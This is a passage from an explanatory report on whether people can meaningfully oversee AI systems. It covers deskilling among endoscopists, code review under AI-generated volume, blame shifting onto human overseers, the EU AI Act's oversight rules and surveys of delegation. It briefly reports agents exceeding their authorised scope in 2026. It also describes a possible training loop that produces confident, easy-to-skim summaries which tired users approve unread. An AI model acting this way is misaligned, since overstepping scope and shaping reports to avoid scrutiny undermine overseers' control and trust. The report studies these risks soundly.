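| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists, AI still in use on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a small loss, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for experienced endoscopists, from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, occurring while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and disappearing some time after the AI is removed. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

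*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* is a three-year study of 53 endoscopists at one centre. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unassisted examinations, and the others showed no significant change, though ordinary experience over three years could hide some deskilling. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill in this field is therefore weak, but none of the three studies would detect a loss that takes decades.

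Even a temporary drop would matter for judging how much AI helps. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they have an AI system. Once they have it, they find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients on days they use it and 22 per cent on days they don't. A trial comparing those days would show a gain of eight percentage points, although detection with the system is only two points higher than it was before the system arrived.

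### More than anyone can read

A reviewer who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each if she never takes a break. That is long enough to see whether a form is complete, but not to ring an employer about a payslip. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do 96 a day and must approve the other 904 decisions with almost no checking. If the office doubles its output without hiring anyone, she has about 14 seconds for each decision.

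Software companies are already running into this limit. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before anyone merges the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

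| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without commenting. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. On these figures, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

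Judging by the company's records, the code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of fixes. The AI reviewers may have done the job well enough, or the old human reviews may have caught less than people thought. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Reviewing also teaches colleagues how a program works, and a company may not notice that it has lost this until something breaks and nobody can explain the code.

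The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on spending for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues put the gain linked to AI at about 1.5 times rather than 2. Reviewers face the same pressure whatever caused the extra code.

Other companies may be under similar pressure. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing volume pushes teams towards AI reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by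 contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people. The rate fell below 30 per cent for those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

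### Who takes the blame

Requiring people to oversee an algorithm could make matters worse if they can't do it. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, yet the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, gives the public a false sense of security, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.

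Fishers on the river might object that a program's forecasts run too low in dry years. The council could answer that a keeper approves every gate movement. But if she has only a few seconds for each one, her approval is a weak safeguard, and it mainly gives the council a reason to ignore the complaint.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the case. One objection is that decisions made by hand have never had to pass such a test. If officials wrongly refuse one claim in ten, those refusals continue while the agency gathers evidence about a program that might do better. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the overseer is the reason for accepting the program. If the agency would use the program even without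 oversight, weak oversight does little harm, but otherwise the agency needs good evidence that the overseer can do the job.

The overseer may also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that the human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

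A crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly for reasons Bainbridge's paper had explained 35 years before the crash.

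AI agents are harder still to oversee. In 2026 agents exceeded their authorised scope several times, and developers paused some of their work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also produces long plans and records faster than users can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work itself.

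Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approval, and tired users tend to approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim. Training may therefore produce more of these summaries, which would make it even easier to approve without thinking. The paper combines an argument with a review of other people's research and doesn't measure this loop.

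One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but pilots learned to supervise autopilots, which also take actions. However, pilots had decades to learn and compulsory training, while most users of AI agents have neither, and the agents change every few months.

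### Two conditions for meaningful control

People who demand "human control" may want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two new online forums about AI agents. In one, whose members ran agents on their own computers, control mostly meant permissions, spending limits and a way to undo mistakes. In the other, about a social network for agents, it had more to do with trust and with who was responsible for what an agent posted.

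In a 2018 contribution to the debate about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, and who could understand both what it might do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

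Suppose the councils have voted to put fish first, and the program keeps the river above a minimum level at the lower town's gauge. The keeper approves every gate movement. In a hot week the water warms and loses oxygen, and the fish die although the level never drops below that minimum. This arrangement fails the tracking condition, because the councils want living fish and the program responds only to the gauge. It probably fails the tracing condition too. The councillors know what the rule is for but not how the program applies it, the supplier's engineers know the program but nothing about the fish, and the keeper knows little about the program or the fish.

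Now suppose the program also measures temperature and oxygen and releases more water when the fish need it. Nobody approves the movements, but a water engineer has tested the program in hot and dry conditions, knows where it is likely to fail, and has publicly accepted responsibility for using it. This arrangement could meet both conditions without a human in the loop. On this account, control depends mostly on work people do before the program starts, and an approval button adds little if nobody has done that work.

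Because the towns disagree, a program could still respond perfectly to the upper town's reasons while the lower town has no control over it. It is also hard to say how well a system meets either condition, because no test produces a score. By contrast, an inspector can easily confirm that an approval button exists, which may be one reason rules so often require one.

### What European law requires

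Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is among the most detailed legal attempts to require more than a button. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits or a job, and safety components in the supply of water. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

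- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

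These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

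The article puts much of the burden on the people who design the system, which partly answers Green's objection. But it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee in an hour. The trained doctors in Pakistan showed that being aware of automation bias isn't enough to resist it. Mitchell and colleagues likewise complain that such frameworks generally describe what overseers should be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. A regulator could close much of this gap by asking providers for test results that show how many planted errors overseers catch at their real working speed.

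### What might help

Making people think before they see the machine's answer has some of the best experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants liked them less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People who commit to an answer first may also resist good advice, as clinicians often did in Campagner and colleagues' study.

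Asking officials to write down their reasons before approving a decision is a weaker version of this, because they have already seen the machine's answer and can copy its reasoning. With 29 seconds for each decision, they will probably paste in the same sentence every time. The requirement makes more sense for a few decisions with serious consequences.

Regular practice without AI is a popular proposal, partly because airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend planned periods of "AI-off" work for doctors, and separate audits of how they perform with and without the system. The audits are a good idea whether or not AI causes deskilling. The evidence that the practice works is weaker than it looks. In the Polish centres, the AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period, so those endoscopists were already doing nearly half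 their work unaided when their detection rate fell. If the fall was real, ordinary work without AI didn't prevent it. Simulated cases with immediate feedback might do better, but that needs testing.

Sampled audits reduce the time needed for oversight. The reviewer with 1,000 decisions could pick 96 at random and check them properly. If a fault affects 3 per cent of decisions, her sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected decision. She will miss most of the individual mistakes, but she can discover that the program has a fault, and the office can then look for the other cases. This works only if she has the power to stop the program, and she will still miss rare disasters.

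Managers can audit the overseer in the same way, by planting known errors and counting how many she catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that she needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors also make faults less rare, which should help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found. But this monitoring is surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could easily use the results to punish people for a workload the employer set. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing whether people still understand the work AI does for them, which a count of approvals can't measure.

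People who appeal a decision have a strong reason to look at it closely, because it is about them, and they are the people most likely to know a fact that the program lacks. But most people who could appeal never do. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. The other 960 are no better off unless the office has to reopen similar cases. Robodebt's successful appellants could not bring this about. Appeals would become a way of finding faults if a certain number of successful appeals on the same ground triggered a review of every similar decision.

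Being able to reverse decisions helps overseers who can't keep up, because they don't have to be paying attention when each decision is made. Developers can usually restore the previous version of a program within minutes, which is probably part of why the company that He and colleagues studied could merge so much unread code. The councils could similarly let their program move the gates freely within limits that keep the effects correctable the next day, and require a careful human decision for anything that would empty the reservoir or dry out the fishery.

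## Usage records and surveys: what people delegate and what they want to keep

People who chat with an AI system usually decide as they go how much to delegate and how closely to check the results, rather than setting limits in advance. AI companies' records of these conversations show some of what people do, and surveys show what people say they would like to do.

### Who leads in a chat

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, over two weeks in April and May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations. They defined a set of labels, an AI model applied them, and Anthropic gave the researchers the grouped results.

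One label measures how much is at stake (criticality), based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake would do.

| Level | Example | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for colleagues | 24% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% |

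More than half of these conversations were therefore consequential or high-stakes. But 34 per cent of all conversations involved no task of this kind, so these two levels make up about 37 per cent of the total. "Consequential" is also a strong word if it includes a client email. The most serious work was legal and financial guidance, where about a quarter of conversations were high-stakes.

Shao and colleagues measured human agency on a five-level scale, from the AI handling the task alone (level 1) to the task requiring continuous human involvement (level 5). In 72 per cent of conversations, a human led and the AI assisted (level 4). In 18 per cent, the AI worked alone or needed minimal human input (levels 1 and 2). The remaining 10 per cent or so were equal partnerships (level 3) or required continuous human involvement. People delegated most when making slides (59 per cent at levels 1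 and 2) and converting documents between formats (53 per cent).

The 72 per cent is better evidence that people stay involved than that they lead, because the model was to choose "human leads, AI assists" when the AI requires human input to complete the task successfully. If a man restarts his router by following a chatbot's instructions and reports after each step which lights are on, the label fits because the chatbot needs his input, even though the chatbot is directing him. Only 4 per cent of conversations about faulty consumer hardware fell into the first two levels, and many of the others may have been like this one.

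The test of the labels was also weak. For each label, the researchers compared the model's choices with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The model agreed with them 56 per cent of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on all ten. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one in nine chance of labelling ten new conversations correctly, and a better chance on ten that its instructions were rewritten to fit.

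People put more work into tasks with higher stakes. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns at the lowest level of stakes to 12.4 at the highest, and the share in which people seemed to use the answer unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Reworking the answer was the most common response at every level, but its share fell from 60 per cent for consequential tasks to 52 per cent for high-stakes ones, where more people only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. That is possible, but asking what a clause in a contract means is a sensible first step for someone with no legal training, and the conversation record doesn't show whether she then consulted a lawyer or just signed the contract.

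About half of the conversations ran into some difficulty, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79 per cent of those the user tried to fix it. Challenging the model's reasoning worked particularly well, with a productive outcome in 82 per cent of cases. However, the labelling model classified the outcomes, and a chatbot that dropped a correct answer when challenged could still score well.

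### Automation and augmentation over time

The study covers only two weeks, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic's own report series, the Anthropic Economic Index, goes back to early 2025. It sorts conversations into five types, which it groups as automation or augmentation. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and "feedback loops", in which the user returns to ask for changes, such as making an email more casual. Augmentation includes working on a task over several rounds, having the AI check one's work, and learning. The term "augmentation" describes how people use the AI, not whether they do better with it.

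Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, compared three periods on the chat website.

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

(The August figures for augmentation and automation follow from the changes that Anthropic reported for November.)

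The 45 per cent for automation in November is much higher than the 18 per cent that Shao and colleagues put at the two most autonomous levels on the same website about six months later. Different definitions probably explain most of this gap. A user who asks for an email and then for a more casual version counts towards automation in the Index, but could easily count as leading on the agency scale. A figure for how much people delegate therefore means little without its definition, and comparisons are safer within one series.

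Within the Index, automation rose and then partly fell. Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure had overstated its speed. Two months later, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly again in February. So the chat figures alone don't show a steady move towards delegation.

They may miss such a move because people take delegated work elsewhere. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to the website and delegate 50. Programmers then move 20 of the delegated tasks to a coding agent and give it 20 new ones. On the website, people now delegate 30 of 80 tasks, or 38 per cent, but overall they delegate 70 of 120, or 58 per cent. Anthropic saw coding move in this direction. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on the website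 and rose by 14 per cent in the programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model.

Businesses account for most API use, and they delegate more than website users do. In the Index's September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of business uses of the API as automation, compared with about half of uses on the website. A firm may decide once to have a program sort its invoices, and the program then sends thousands of requests without anyone deciding again, so the 77 per cent doesn't measure how often people at companies chose to delegate.

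Automation in the API then fell sharply in the February data, but the drop is hard to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become a large part of API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the Index labels separately. If a programmer hands over one job and the agent sends 30 requests, the Index may record 30 tasks. A change in the API figures could therefore reflect how the software divides its work more than any decision by businesses.

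Changes to the website may have had a similar effect. Anthropic suggested that new features in late 2025, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, encouraged people to work with the model over several rounds. The users changed too. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations and coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because of student holidays and partly because more casual users signed up. People who had joined at least six months earlier gave fewer directive orders and worked through more tasks over several rounds. They may have learned that this gets better results, or people who preferred to work that way may have been the ones who stayed.

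The June edition, *Cadences* (Anthropic, 2026), offers better evidence of how delegation differs between products. It rated how much the model decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those on the website and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of this difference came from people using Claude Code to make different things, and the rest from people delegating more when making the same things. A blog post typically took 13 rounds with the model on the website or in Cowork, but only one human request in Claude Code.

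Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but when Anthropic compared only conversations with its mid-range model, Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. The product seems to matter more than the model. But people may choose Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the product itself changes their habits.

Across all these products, people are probably delegating more, because agents that they use in a more hands-off way account for a growing share of use. The size of the increase is unknown. Applying one measure to the same people across chat, agents and the API for several years would resolve much of the uncertainty.

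Anthropic's own staff are an extreme example of delegation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, employees' AI agents ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents, a task the company calls "meta-work". Few workplaces have as much access to AI or as much reason to use it, but a study of chat conversations would miss this kind of delegation even where it is common.

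### Learning from the AI

Whether delegation weakens people's skills depends partly on whether they also use AI to learn. In 70 per cent of the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, the user was trying to learn or understand something. The model taught in 67 per cent of those, or 47 per cent of all conversations. Only 15 per cent of the teaching was academic help, while health and lifestyle questions and software each made up 18 per cent.

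These figures measure what the model did, not what users learned. A clear explanation of compound interest counts as teaching even if the user only wanted the total. The model taught about equally often in all 19 countries with enough conversations, but users asked for more explanation in countries that scored higher on an index of how ready governments are for AI (a correlation of 0.54). In lower-scoring countries, users more often took the answer as it was. Shao and colleagues fear that this could widen existing inequalities. With only 19 countries, though, differences in users' jobs or ages could produce the same pattern.

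Anthropic also surveyed its users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their conversations. About 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated the most were about as likely to say so as the rest, and were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill, and that enthusiasts may simply delegate more. The sample was also unusual. Women, who delegated less than men in similar jobs, made up only 12 per cent of it, and about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics.

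### What people say they would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI before to rate everyday tasks. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

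The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" 15 per cent of the time and "none" 16 per cent, and most of the other answers fell in the middle or above. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average answer was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude was related to this preference, holding the other attitudes constant and adjusting for similarity among each person's nine answers.

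| One point more on a five-point scale | Change in how much people want the AI to do | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| Wanting the AI to lead | +0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Collaboration | +0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.03 |

People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more, but how people answered about collaboration was not measurably related to how much they wanted the AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues take this to mean that automation and collaboration aren't opposites, which fits their distinction between doing a task and leading it. For example, someone may want an agent to do most of the work on a holiday plan and still want to be involved throughout.

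The wording of the question about collaboration limits this conclusion. The paper uses "desired collaboration" for people's answers about how much collaboration a task would need to succeed. A person may think that a tax return needs a lot of collaboration and wish that it didn't. The result shows that people who think a task needs their involvement don't want noticeably less automation, but it doesn't show how people who enjoy being involved would answer. The result for leadership is less informative than it looks, because wanting an AI to lead a task is similar to wanting it to do most of the task.

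People also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In about 66 per cent of the usable answers, people asked for help or support. In 48 per cent they asked the AI to do something itself, and in 26 per cent they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep the important decisions. Yet only 9 per cent of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say. Nobody asked about these directly, so many people may have taken them for granted, but the answers are only weak evidence that most people would insist on them.

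The scale that Shao and colleagues applied to conversations comes from an earlier Stanford survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao, Zope and others. They asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their jobs, and asked AI experts how much human involvement each task required. Workers welcomed automation for about 46 per cent of the tasks, and most often wanted the third level of agency, an equal partnership. Wheeler and colleagues note that for nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than the experts considered technically necessary.

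That gap is one of the more direct pieces of evidence that people want to keep some work a machine could do. The workers may enjoy it, fear for their jobs, or know about difficulties that the experts overlooked. A better machine would remove only the third reason. The newer survey found a similar mixture outside paid work, and Anthropic's users gave similarly mixed answers when asked about their hopes for the economy in ten years. Over half described meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

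Workers wanted an equal partnership, and human-led conversations were the most common kind on Claude.ai, but these findings don't show that people keep more control than they want. The workers were imagining agents that could do their jobs, while the chat users had chosen a tool that waits for the next message. A model also rated the conversations, using the definition that could count the man with the router as leading.

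People's stated wishes don't reliably predict their behaviour, as the pilots who got a false engine alert showed. Wheeler and colleagues' participants judged imaginary agents that never made mistakes, took no effort to check and never interrupted them with repeated requests for approval. Someone who says she would review every payment may stop after the first hundred go through without a problem.

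### Decisions that affect everyone

Fewer surveys ask about delegating decisions that affect other people than about delegating decisions such as one's own travel plans, where people give up only their own say. In a related survey, published in February 2023 as *The Future of Human Agency*, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether, by 2035, smart machines would be designed to let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

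A margin of error doesn't apply to this result, because Pew and Elon invited experts they knew of, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The result shows what one group of informed people expected in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The question is also about how machines will be designed, rather than how much control people will seek. People might not bother to take control even when machines make it easy, or they might fight hard for control over badly designed ones. The conversation records can't confirm or refute the forecast, because a person who opens a chat window has already chosen to take part, unlike somebody whose loan application a bank's program rejects.

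In June 2025 Pew surveyed a representative sample of about 5,000 US adults. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, half were more worried than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. Among Wheeler and colleagues' own participants, 62 per cent viewed AI positively, so their answers probably overstate how much the public would delegate.

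Pew also asked what role AI should play in particular decisions. Most people accepted at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. This roughly matches the difference between forecasting the river and deciding who gets water first. People may accept AI in a task that sounds technical without realising how much it will shape the decision. The Dutch childcare affair, for example, began as a search for fraud, but officials made far-reaching choices about how to treat the families their model picked out. Opinions may also have changed since 2025, after a year of publicity about AI incidents.

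Almost none of this evidence concerns groups that decide together. The conversation records follow one account at a time, and none of the nine areas in Wheeler and colleagues' survey was politics or community affairs. Suppose a councillor from the upper town asks a chatbot for an order of priority for the river, rejects two drafts and rewrites the third. By the measures used for chats, she was closely involved in a consequential task and led it throughout. But the lower town had no part in the conversation, and the record wouldn't show whether anyone there got to vote on the result.
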